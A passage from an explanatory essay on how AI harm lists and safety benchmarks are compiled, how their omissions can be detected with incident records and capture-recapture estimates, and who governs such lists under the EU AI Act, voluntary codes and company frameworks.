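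In XL-SafetyBench, models reduced the candidates to seven in each of five categories, and two native speakers per country chose the best five. Like SeeGULL's raters, these speakers judged entries but did not add any, so a harm that the web search missed could not get onto the list. Jeonse fraud was easy to find because it has received a lot of publicity. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their topics came from issues already in public view and could leave out problems that people rarely discuss.

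In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how they used models at every stage of building RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore. It covers Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They began with comments from local web forums and used a model to rewrite some as chatbot requests. Other models wrote new examples that existing safety filters got wrong, either by missing a harm or by flagging harmless slang. A human reviewer removed examples that made no sense or didn't match the way Singaporeans talk.

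Six Singlish speakers sorted 50 examples into six kinds of harm: hate, sexual content, self-harm, insults, violence and "all other misconduct". The researchers compared these labels with those of six models, and the three models that agreed best with the speakers then labelled all 1,341 examples by majority vote. As in OpenAI's Moderation tool, none of the six kinds is specifically about false information.

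Native speakers had the most influence on the translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Ordinary translation software often softens abuse or mistranslates slang, which can turn a harmful example into a harmless one. For 20 examples in each language, local language professionals compared three models' translations and wrote their own when none captured the meaning or the offence. They then voted over two more rounds. GPT-4o mini translated the whole set using these examples as a guide, and other language experts rated a sample. The Chinese and Malay translations scored within 0.2 points of the human-approved ones on a five-point scale.

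The translation was careful to preserve each example's meaning, but all the examples in the other three languages came from the Singlish list. If Tamil speakers in Singapore face a harm that nobody wrote about in Singlish, the Tamil version will omit it, just as a Korean translation of an American list omits jeonse fraud. Chua and colleagues also reused the Singlish labels for the translations, so the labels do not show where Tamil speakers would find a remark more or less offensive than Singlish speakers would.

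A team could still use the method to produce a separate Tamil list by starting again from Tamil forums. This would take more work than translating the Singlish examples, though the models could do much of the rewriting and labelling once Tamil speakers had checked that the models did both well.

SEA-SafeguardBench gave native speakers the most freedom to name harms, but this approach depended on finding qualified annotators. Tasawong and colleagues found none who met their requirements for Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor, so the benchmark has no subjects chosen by people from those countries.

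## How can anyone tell that a list has missed something?

Suppose the benefits office now has forty entries from a model, a few more from its caseworkers and several from claimants. The manager needs evidence from outside the combined list to tell how many harms are still missing, because the list's length doesn't show that. She can compare the list with harms that AI systems have already caused, use the overlap between the separate lists to estimate how many harms nobody has listed, or watch what the chatbot does without working from a list.

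### Comparing lists with recorded harm

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Several public databases collect such events, mostly from news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit reports and volunteer editors review them.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 of these incidents with the risks that developers and researchers write down. The developers' risks came from 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had not filled in the details the template asked for. The team used GPT-4o to extract risks from the rest, which gave 2,863 after duplicates were removed. The researchers' risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held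 967.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

(The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the other five.)

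Developers wrote mainly about bias and technical faults, and gave misuse less than a fifth of its share among incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook misuse and misinformation. For misuse, that conclusion fits developers much better than researchers, who gave it a 17% share, not far below its 22% among incidents. The developers' percentages count copied text every time it appears, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, so a few popular cards may strongly affect those percentages.

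A list can cover a topic even if few of its entries are about it, however. Six per cent of the Repository's 967 risks is still about 58 entries on misinformation. An entry can also be of little use to a tester. One developer listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk of a video model. Realistic faces could lead to many harms, including the deepfake videos used to swindle immigrants in Canada. To find omissions, someone has to start from each incident and look for an entry that would have led to a test for it.

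Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, came closer to doing this. They combined two published harm taxonomies and sorted 499 generative-AI incidents into them by hand, adding or changing categories where the incidents didn't fit. They found one harm that the literature they reviewed had not named. Several magazines had closed their online submission pages because editors could not cope with the number of poor AI-written stories. The researchers called this "overburdening ecosystems". Only one of the 41 harms in their final list was new, which suggests that published taxonomies cover reported harms well at this level of detail.

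Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, while false statements by the model contributed to 56. A tester who plays the user and reads the chatbot's replies would not see the magazine editors' problem. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most of the harm fell on the person using the system, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI.

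### What companies disclose

Researchers can also check a list against the later record of the company that wrote it. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their important risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. They checked whether those reports mentioned the same type of risk as the incident, using the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

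For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company mentioned the risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. The omissions depended heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of incident | Never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security weaknesses | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Harm to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 98% |

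One incident in the last group was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed no risk of that type.

Disclosure has improved for some harms. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For harms to society, the share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. When a company had not disclosed a risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases.

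These reports are a poor guide to what companies know or test. The rules cover what would matter to an investor, so a company can leave out a public harm that it understands well. The matching was also generous, since a general warning about inaccurate output would count as disclosing a wrong appeal deadline. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat their figure for disclosed incidents as an upper limit.

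### Why incident records are a biased yardstick

The claimant who lost a payment because of the old Somali leaflet is in none of these databases, because no journalist wrote about her. Li and colleagues warn that incident records miss harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of critical thinking, because the databases define an incident as a single event. Records also miss what people hide, including unauthorised use of AI at work. Sensational harms that the public easily understands, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported.

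When researchers list more social and environmental harm than incident databases record, the researchers may be exaggerating it, or the databases may be missing it. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace.

News coverage also varies by place and politics. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, both real and feared. About half covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and only 1.9% covered environmental risks. Harmful content, such as sexual deepfakes, appeared in 15.6% of the articles from the Middle East and 6.2% of those from Asia. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania wrote about threats to humanity's existence in 23.1% of their articles, compared with 7.2% for the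 whole collection. A threat list drawn from one region's newspapers would also reflect that region's editorial priorities.

Even this collection was narrow, with only English-language articles and none from Latin America. Paywalls, sign-up pages and missing pages kept the researchers from collecting the text of nearly three quarters of the articles they had selected. They also reported results for only six of their twelve broad categories, because GPT-4o could not reliably recognise the others. One of the omitted categories covered poor performance and service failures, where a wrong deadline would probably go.

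News can still expose gaps in an official list. When Allaham and colleagues sorted a sample of 1,060 harms by hand, they needed 16 categories that the AIR taxonomy lacked, including over-reliance, emotional harm and environmental damage. AutoRedTeamer took its 314 risks from AIR, so its tests had no category for these harms.

A record of failures also depends on whose harm it counts. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 incidents and kept 134 examples in which a conversation with an AI system had harmed the organisation running it. Damage to reputation made up 87% of the harms, and misinformation was the most common hazard, at 33%. The magazine editors would not qualify, and the claimant would qualify only if her story damaged the office's reputation.

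Recorded incidents are good evidence that a harm belongs on a list, but their absence is weak evidence for leaving it off.

### Carrying an incident over to a new product

A new chatbot has no incidents of its own, so its developers have to learn from those of other systems. *RiskLens* describes a tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a product. GPT-4o describes the product and each incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A ranking model scores each incident on its matching features and on how similar its description is to the product's, then returns the five highest-scoring incidents. Another model then writes a scenario in which something similar happens to the new product.

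For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool suggested a case in which users of a companion chatbot could see other people's private conversations. The chatbot is from a different industry, but the wallet could fail in the same way. Searching only by the similarity of the descriptions turned up a dispute over the images used to train an art program.

GPT-4o compared suggestions from the two methods and picked the tool's in 86.2% of cases. This result may be biased towards the tool because GPT-4o also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking model, but its judgments matched a human rater's on 86% of a sample of 50. For products that appeared after the training period, it picked the tool's suggestions almost as often, in 85.3% of cases.

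Twenty-one people with experience of AI then used the tool to assess a product. They rated their risk plans higher afterwards, but there was no comparison group and nobody else judged the plans. More usefully, they pointed out what the eight features left out, such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the model, and GPT-4o now rated its suggestions better in 91.4% of cases. The judging instructions had also changed, so the rise doesn't show how much the new features helped.

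The retrained model gave little weight to some of these additions. A match on country had a weight of 0.087 and a match on vulnerable groups 0.193, compared with 0.839 for where and how the product runs. For the benefits office, an incident involving another group of claimants who don't read English could matter more than one involving another web chatbot. The manager would also want to know how many of the suggested harms a team had previously missed, but the experiments didn't count them.

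### Estimating what nobody has listed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. If many of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included most of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. Two inspectors read the same document separately, and a defect that both find counts as a recaptured animal.

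The same calculation works for threat lists:

estimated total = harms on list A × harms on list B ÷ harms on both

In an invented example, a model lists 30 harms and a group of caseworkers, working separately, lists 20. Twelve harms are on both lists, so the caseworkers found 40% of the model's 30. If they also found 40% of all harms, their 20 are from a total of 50 (20 ÷ 0.4). The two lists together contain 38 different harms, so an estimated 12 are on neither.

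The estimate assumes that all harms are equally easy to think of and that the lists are independent, meaning that a harm on one list is no more or less likely than any other harm to appear on the second. Lists from similar models violate both assumptions because models tend to return the same common ideas, as the brainstorming studies found. Suppose there are really 50 harms. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to the estimate when the second list comes from a similar model, or from a specialist who covers mostly different subjects.

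| | Independent lists | Two similar models | A model and a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second list | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| On both lists | 12 | 18 | 5 |
| Different harms found | 38 | 32 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 33 | 120 |
| Estimated number missed | 12 | 1 | 75 |
| Number actually missed | 12 | 18 | 5 |

The two similar models missed 18 harms, although the estimate suggests they found almost everything. The model and the specialist missed only five, but the estimate for them is 75. A manager who trusted these estimates would stop after the worst search and keep looking after the best one.

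*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that when several AI agents search for relevant items, the overlap between their findings can give a minimum for the number they all missed. This holds if an item that one agent finds is at least as likely as others to be found by another. The two similar models have therefore missed at least one harm, but knowing that isn't much help. The proof sets no maximum, because there may be any number of items that none of the agents would ever find. If no model has information about the Somali leaflet, adding more models won't bring it into the estimate.

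### How well the estimates work

Software engineers could test the method because they had documents with known defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used results from professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected eight such documents, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. The researchers combined the inspectors into every possible team of each size and compared the method's estimates with the actual number of defects.

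The capture-recapture estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and the best one for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, a version that allowed some defects to be easier to find than others was typically off by 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, which they blame on assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet. They got better results by correcting the estimates with experience from earlier inspections.

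The NASA inspectors were different people, but Chang and Zhang show how little another run of the same model can add. If three runs produce nine harms that appear in only one run each, a fourth run will add at most three new harms on average (9 ÷ 3). When that number falls to zero, the manager has learned that another run of the model should add no new harms. The limit doesn't apply to another source, such as a claimant.

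Human reviewers overlap much less. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used a related method to examine the comments that scientists make when they review one another's papers. A paper's reviewers raised 27 different issues between them, and 81% of those issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The study estimated that the reviewers had together found 31% of what further reviewers of the same kind would raise. The estimate excludes anything that such reviewers would never mention.

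The answer also depends on what counts as the same harm. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimated how many distinct points a model could make about various tasks, grouping points by the words they shared. Under a strict grouping rule, nearly every point counted as new, so the supply looked endless. Under a looser rule, the same data gave totals between about 190 and 550. Merging entries can inflate coverage, and it also makes two lists overlap more, which lowers the estimate of what is missing.

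An older method doesn't need a second list. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in software before testing it. If testers find eight of ten planted defects, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, provided both kinds are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find. The office could put ten known faults into a copy of its chatbot and count how many its tests catch, but someone would have to think of those faults first.

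Chang and Zhang conclude that, without assumptions about the agents, the only way to measure what they missed is to check a random sample of the items they passed over. In their example, three AI reviewers reject 800 of 1,000 papers, and an expert reads 192 of the 800 to estimate how many good papers the reviewers missed. Nobody can sample unlisted harms this way, because there is no complete collection of harms to draw from, but the office can randomly sample what its chatbot has said.

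### Looking without a list

Before release, the office could let members of the public try the chatbot and report whatever seems wrong. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends adding this kind of public red teaming to expert testing, because the public may find failures and unexpected uses that experts don't consider, including failures in other cultures and languages. Participants need no technical training. Evidence for the method is still limited, and *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that few organisations have tried to run large public exercises, despite broad support for them.

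If the office asks Somali speakers to bring the questions they would normally take to a caseworker, someone may well ask about an appeal. A welfare adviser would still have to check the answer.

Some harms appear only after release, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that red teaming can miss those that arise when many people use a system. An open reporting channel can catch some of them, especially if people can describe the problem in their own words. On a form with a menu of categories, the outdated deadline would fall under "other", where it might go unread. Companies rarely make such reports public themselves. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

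Reviewers can find faults that nobody has noticed or complained about by checking each answer in a random sample of saved conversations. But a sample drawn from all conversations can miss an error that affects only a small group. Suppose, in another invented example, that one conversation in 50 is in Somali and that one in 50 of those contains the wrong deadline. A random sample of 200 conversations has about an 8% chance of including the error, while a random sample of 200 Somali conversations has about a 98% chance. The office can choose the Somali sample without suspecting a problem with appeals, because the records show which language people used.

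Reviewers can also use Good-Turing estimation to estimate the chance that the next fault they find will be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of faults seen. If reviewers find 60 faults and six kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 10%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies related mathematics to the conditions that a machine-learning system meets in use. A Good-Turing estimate holds only while people keep using the system in the same way, and only for faults that the reviewers can recognise.

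An office that gives the reading to another model to save time may still miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested an automated judge on records from AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Statisticians can often correct an error rate when they know how often a test misses, but they do so by scaling up the flagged cases, and here there were none. In Le Jeune and colleagues' tests, commercial moderation services detected only 10% to 50% of the unsafe conversations. General-purpose language models did better when the researchers told them what to look for, but that again requires a list.

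Even a careful human reader could find nothing wrong with the Somali conversation, which contains a polite answer and a grateful reply. The harm happens weeks later, when the office rejects the appeal. The office also has a record of the rejection. If it counted late appeals by language before and after the chatbot's release, a rise among Somali speakers would give it a reason to read their conversations about deadlines.

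## Who has the authority to set or challenge the list?

Suppose the Somali tenants' group hears about the outdated deadline and asks the benefits office to test for it. The manager replies that the list is final. The group's options, and whether it ever sees the list, depend on the rules that govern the office.

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessors do not simply find a system's impacts, because institutions have to agree on what counts as one. They use "harm" for what happens to people and "impact" for the measurable thing counted in its place. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how far a project would raise the level of a pollutant in a river, but doesn't measure the harms, which are illness and inedible crops. A harm becomes an impact only when somebody has a duty to identify it and to justify or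 reduce it.

An impact assessment can leave out a major harm. In 2018 Facebook had a consultancy assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused it of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee. The consultants worked from the standard international list of rights and reported impacts on security, privacy and free expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with what Facebook had done or could do to help.

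### What follows from the argument

Metcalf and colleagues stress that something "constructed" can still be real. The claimant lost her payment whether or not anyone counts the loss, so their argument gives no reason to treat harms as matters of opinion or all lists as equally good.

An assessment cannot be used to prove its own completeness. If someone asks an office how it knows its assessment is adequate, it can answer that the assessment detected the possible harms. If they ask how it knows what the possible harms are, it can only point to the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the assessor's regress. They think the way to end the regress is a forum, a body such as a regulator that receives the assessment and can demand changes to the system.

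They also argue that no institution can settle the list alone. Regulators lack technical knowledge and contact with affected communities. Companies tend to define compliance in their own terms and to measure what their products already record. Outside auditors can't see the design or require changes. The list should therefore come from a consensus among all three groups and the people affected.

But a consensus can also have gaps. The models, experts and laypeople in the Futures Wheel study all overlooked environmental risks. Metcalf and colleagues argue from the history of impact assessment and did not measure whether assessments with a strong forum find more harms. Their argument is stronger about what happens after someone finds a harm, because without a forum the finding may not lead to any change.

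Publicity sometimes holds companies to account as a forum would. The Gender Shades project showed in 2018 that commercial facial analysis was least accurate for dark-skinned women. A year later, a follow-up found significantly less bias in the products that the project had audited than in others. Companies that the project had not named were under less pressure to change.

### The European assessment

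We can compare the formal regimes by asking who writes the first list, whom the writers must consult, whether an outsider can add a harm, whether the writers must record what they left out, and whether they publish the list.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal answers. Under the current text, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 27* reproduces, certain organisations, including public bodies and private companies that provide public services, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Each organisation writes its own assessment, which must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to each, and describe the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The organisation then sends the completed form to a national authority.

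This would help with the deadline, because the office would have to think about Somali speakers as a group. But the article doesn't require the office to ask them anything. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding, only suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of affected groups.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the assessment easier to complete. An organisation may now refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it. The EU's AI Office must also design a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. These changes also influence what the list contains. A data protection assessment starts from the use of personal data, so an organisation that mostly copies from it could easily miss harms that can occur without any misuse of data, such as those caused by a wrong deadline.

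The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on eligibility for public benefits. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, both give this date. The Act therefore does not yet oblige a benefits office to write the assessment in December 2026.

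Even then, the duty might not cover the office's chatbot, because it answers questions and does not decide who is eligible. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, wants the Act's exemptions from high-risk status read narrowly to avoid loopholes, and has called for clear guidance on the assessments. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, offers public bodies a five-phase method and a questionnaire.

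If the duty did apply, the tenants' group could complain to the national authority that the office had left out a specific risk to an affected group. The European Union's AI Office can also act on complaints, but mainly about systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. In either case, an official decides what happens, and the tenants' group has no right to add an entry to the list.

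### Codes, standards and company frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter fixes four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

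The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, taking into account information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. Outsiders can therefore influence the list, but they have to go through these officials and experts. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission must publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate, though the public may not see the full list for any particular model.

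Three other regimes are voluntary guidance. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, is a method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of its four parts covers engaging stakeholders. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, explains how to carry out and document an impact assessment. The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has the clearest advice on omissions. It recommends that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure.

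Whoever owns such a framework can also remove categories from it. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A team that took its categories from a framework revised this way could lose its entry on misinformation without deciding to drop it.

AI companies write their own frameworks for the most severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and they note that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable,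 severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework, and neither company needed an outside body's approval for its change.

The table compares the regimes, using the 2025 versions of the company frameworks.

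| Regime | Who writes the first list? | Whom must they consult? | Can an outsider add a harm? | Must they record exclusions? | Do they publish the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights assessment | The organisation using the system | Nobody | No, but anyone can complain | No | Public bodies register a summary |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | The code fixes four risks, and the developer finds the rest | No particular community | Only indirectly | They describe the search, not each rejected risk | A summary, in some cases |
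| HUDERIA | The organisation doing the assessment | Nobody, but it recommends engaging affected people | Through that engagement | Not binding | Not binding |
| NIST framework | The organisation using it | Nobody, but it recommends seeking outside feedback | Through that feedback | Recommended for risks left unmeasured | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | The organisation doing the assessment | Nobody, but it covers interested parties | No right to | No binding duty | Not required |
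| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | The company | Nobody outside | No formal right | No, though OpenAI explained dropping persuasion | Yes, the main categories |

None of these regimes appears to have a specific rule for model-generated lists, though NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI describes red teaming by models and people together. Article 27 makes the organisation responsible for the assessment but doesn't require it to disclose who or what identified the risks. An authority could receive a tidy form about Somali speakers and have no way to tell whether the entries came from an interpreter or from a single request to a chatbot.

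*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a stronger system, in which a government agency would receive every assessment, require public consultation, publish parts of the documents and make developers fix harms that a design change could reduce. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, would also let the public contest both the documents and the agency's judgments in court. Under those rules, the tenants' group could challenge the manager's refusal, and could also challenge the agency's decision if it sided with her.

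### A panel that ranks somebody else's list

Inviting more experts does not necessarily give them a say in what is on the list. The 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated risks over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's answers between rounds. The organisers had already chosen the 24 risk domains, which are the subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.

| Area | Risk domains |
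|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
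| Society and environment | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluing of human effort; competitive races; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system failures | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from multiple agents |

The researchers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two methods reached 826 people, of whom 163 took part. The researchers also opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, so the experience of losing a payment would not have qualified a claimant who filled in the form.

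The panel included 91 people from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, six from the Middle East, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Except in a final question about their top concerns, participants rated only the domains they said they knew, so the number of potential raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

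On a five-point scale of expected severity, dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These gaps are far too small to support a strict ranking. The order also changed with the question, as overreliance ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when participants chose their three greatest concerns from all 24 domains.

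The severity scale put a direct financial loss of less than $10,000 in the lowest category, "negligible", which would include the claimant's missed payment. If a thousand claimants each lost $500, the total would be only "minor". These thresholds are reasonable for a study that compares possible catastrophes, but a benefits office that borrowed the scale would probably never test for a wrong deadline.

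AI welfare was on the list, but the severity scale had no category for harm to an AI system, much like the scorer that had no category for false information. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that it was unimportant.

Panelists could explain their ratings in writing. One asked for another category of affected person, such as someone denied a loan because of bias, though this may not have been a gap, since the study already had a broad category for people affected by AI decisions. Comments could influence other panelists' ratings, but the panel could not vote on adding a twenty-fifth domain.

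A language model also had a small part in what the panel saw. In the examples the researchers published, an AI-generated summary of the comments appears above the comments. The researchers reviewed the model's work and participants could read the originals, so the summaries probably did little harm. Still, a comment that the summary left out would have been easier to miss.

### The case for a short list

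Developers and some safety researchers want a short list chosen by experts, because testers have limited time and some harms would be irreversible. A team that spreads its effort over every risk in the MIT repository might spend only a few minutes on whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The Delphi researchers similarly say that splitting the 24 domains further would have asked too much of their panel.

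A short list also makes a company's promises easier to check. The company can state in advance what it will do if a model passes a threshold for cyberattacks, but it could hardly do the same for every way a chatbot might mislead someone.

A report can narrow its list of risks and still disclose what it leaves out. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after what they describe as extensive consultation. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable there because so much is uncertain. They note in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and they point to a United Nations panel that considers broader concerns.

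### The case against it

Critics reply that the people who build a system should not define its failures. Watkins, Moss and colleagues write in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that defining an impact is an ethical choice that puts some concerns, events or communities ahead of others. Expertise in AI doesn't settle whether a lost benefit payment matters more than an insult.

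The rules for choosing entries can also favour harms that developers already know how to measure. Metcalf and colleagues observe that researchers have built many measures of unequal treatment between groups that US employment law protects, and far fewer for other harms. A harm can stay off the list indefinitely if it must be measurable to get on and nobody develops measures for unlisted harms.

The Delphi results give the critics some support. Competitive races, concentration of power and false information were among the panel's five most severe risks, and none was a tracked category in OpenAI's 2025 framework. Defenders can fairly answer that a tester can't provoke a competitive race in a chatbot, and that companies test for false information under other policies. The framework was also designed for catastrophes, not for errors such as a wrong appeal deadline.

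That answer works only if somebody else is responsible for the deadline. The model's developer may think the deadline is the office's responsibility, while the office assumes that the developer has tested for wrong answers. Critics can add that automated testing has weakened the argument that time is scarce. Defenders would reply that tests for the most serious harms still need specialists, and that openness has risks, because a detailed public entry about a biological weapon could help someone build one.

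Both sides have a good point. Severity is a sensible basis for deciding where scarce specialists should work, but a poor reason to refuse to hear about a harm that someone could test in an afternoon.

### A fixed core with an open route

One compromise is a core list of failures that nobody may remove, and a way for anyone to propose additions. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, already calls for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. The screening is meant to protect consumers and users' mental health, and it would also be useful for public services.

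The benefits office could keep its ten highest-ranked harms as the core and reserve 40 of its 200 test questions for additions. People would use a form in English and Somali to describe, in their own words, what happened or might happen. Someone outside the project team would answer within a month and publish the reason for every refusal, leaving out personal details and anything dangerous. The tenants' group would propose adding the appeal deadline to the list, and 20 of the reserved questions, written in Somali, would be enough to test it.

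Defenders of short lists would worry about the number of submissions. A language model can write a thousand plausible ones in an afternoon, and a reviewer who merges them to save time could lose the one about the leaflet. The office could ask each person for a concrete example, but it should not insist on proof of harm, because some claimants don't know that the chatbot misled them. The core would keep its 160 questions however many proposals arrived.

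Critics would ask who appoints the reviewer, because if the manager does, the office is still judging its own list. They would want the tenants' group to be able to appeal a refusal to an ombudsman or regulator that could order the test. The office might object to the delay, but it could release the English version while the appeal about the Somali one was pending.
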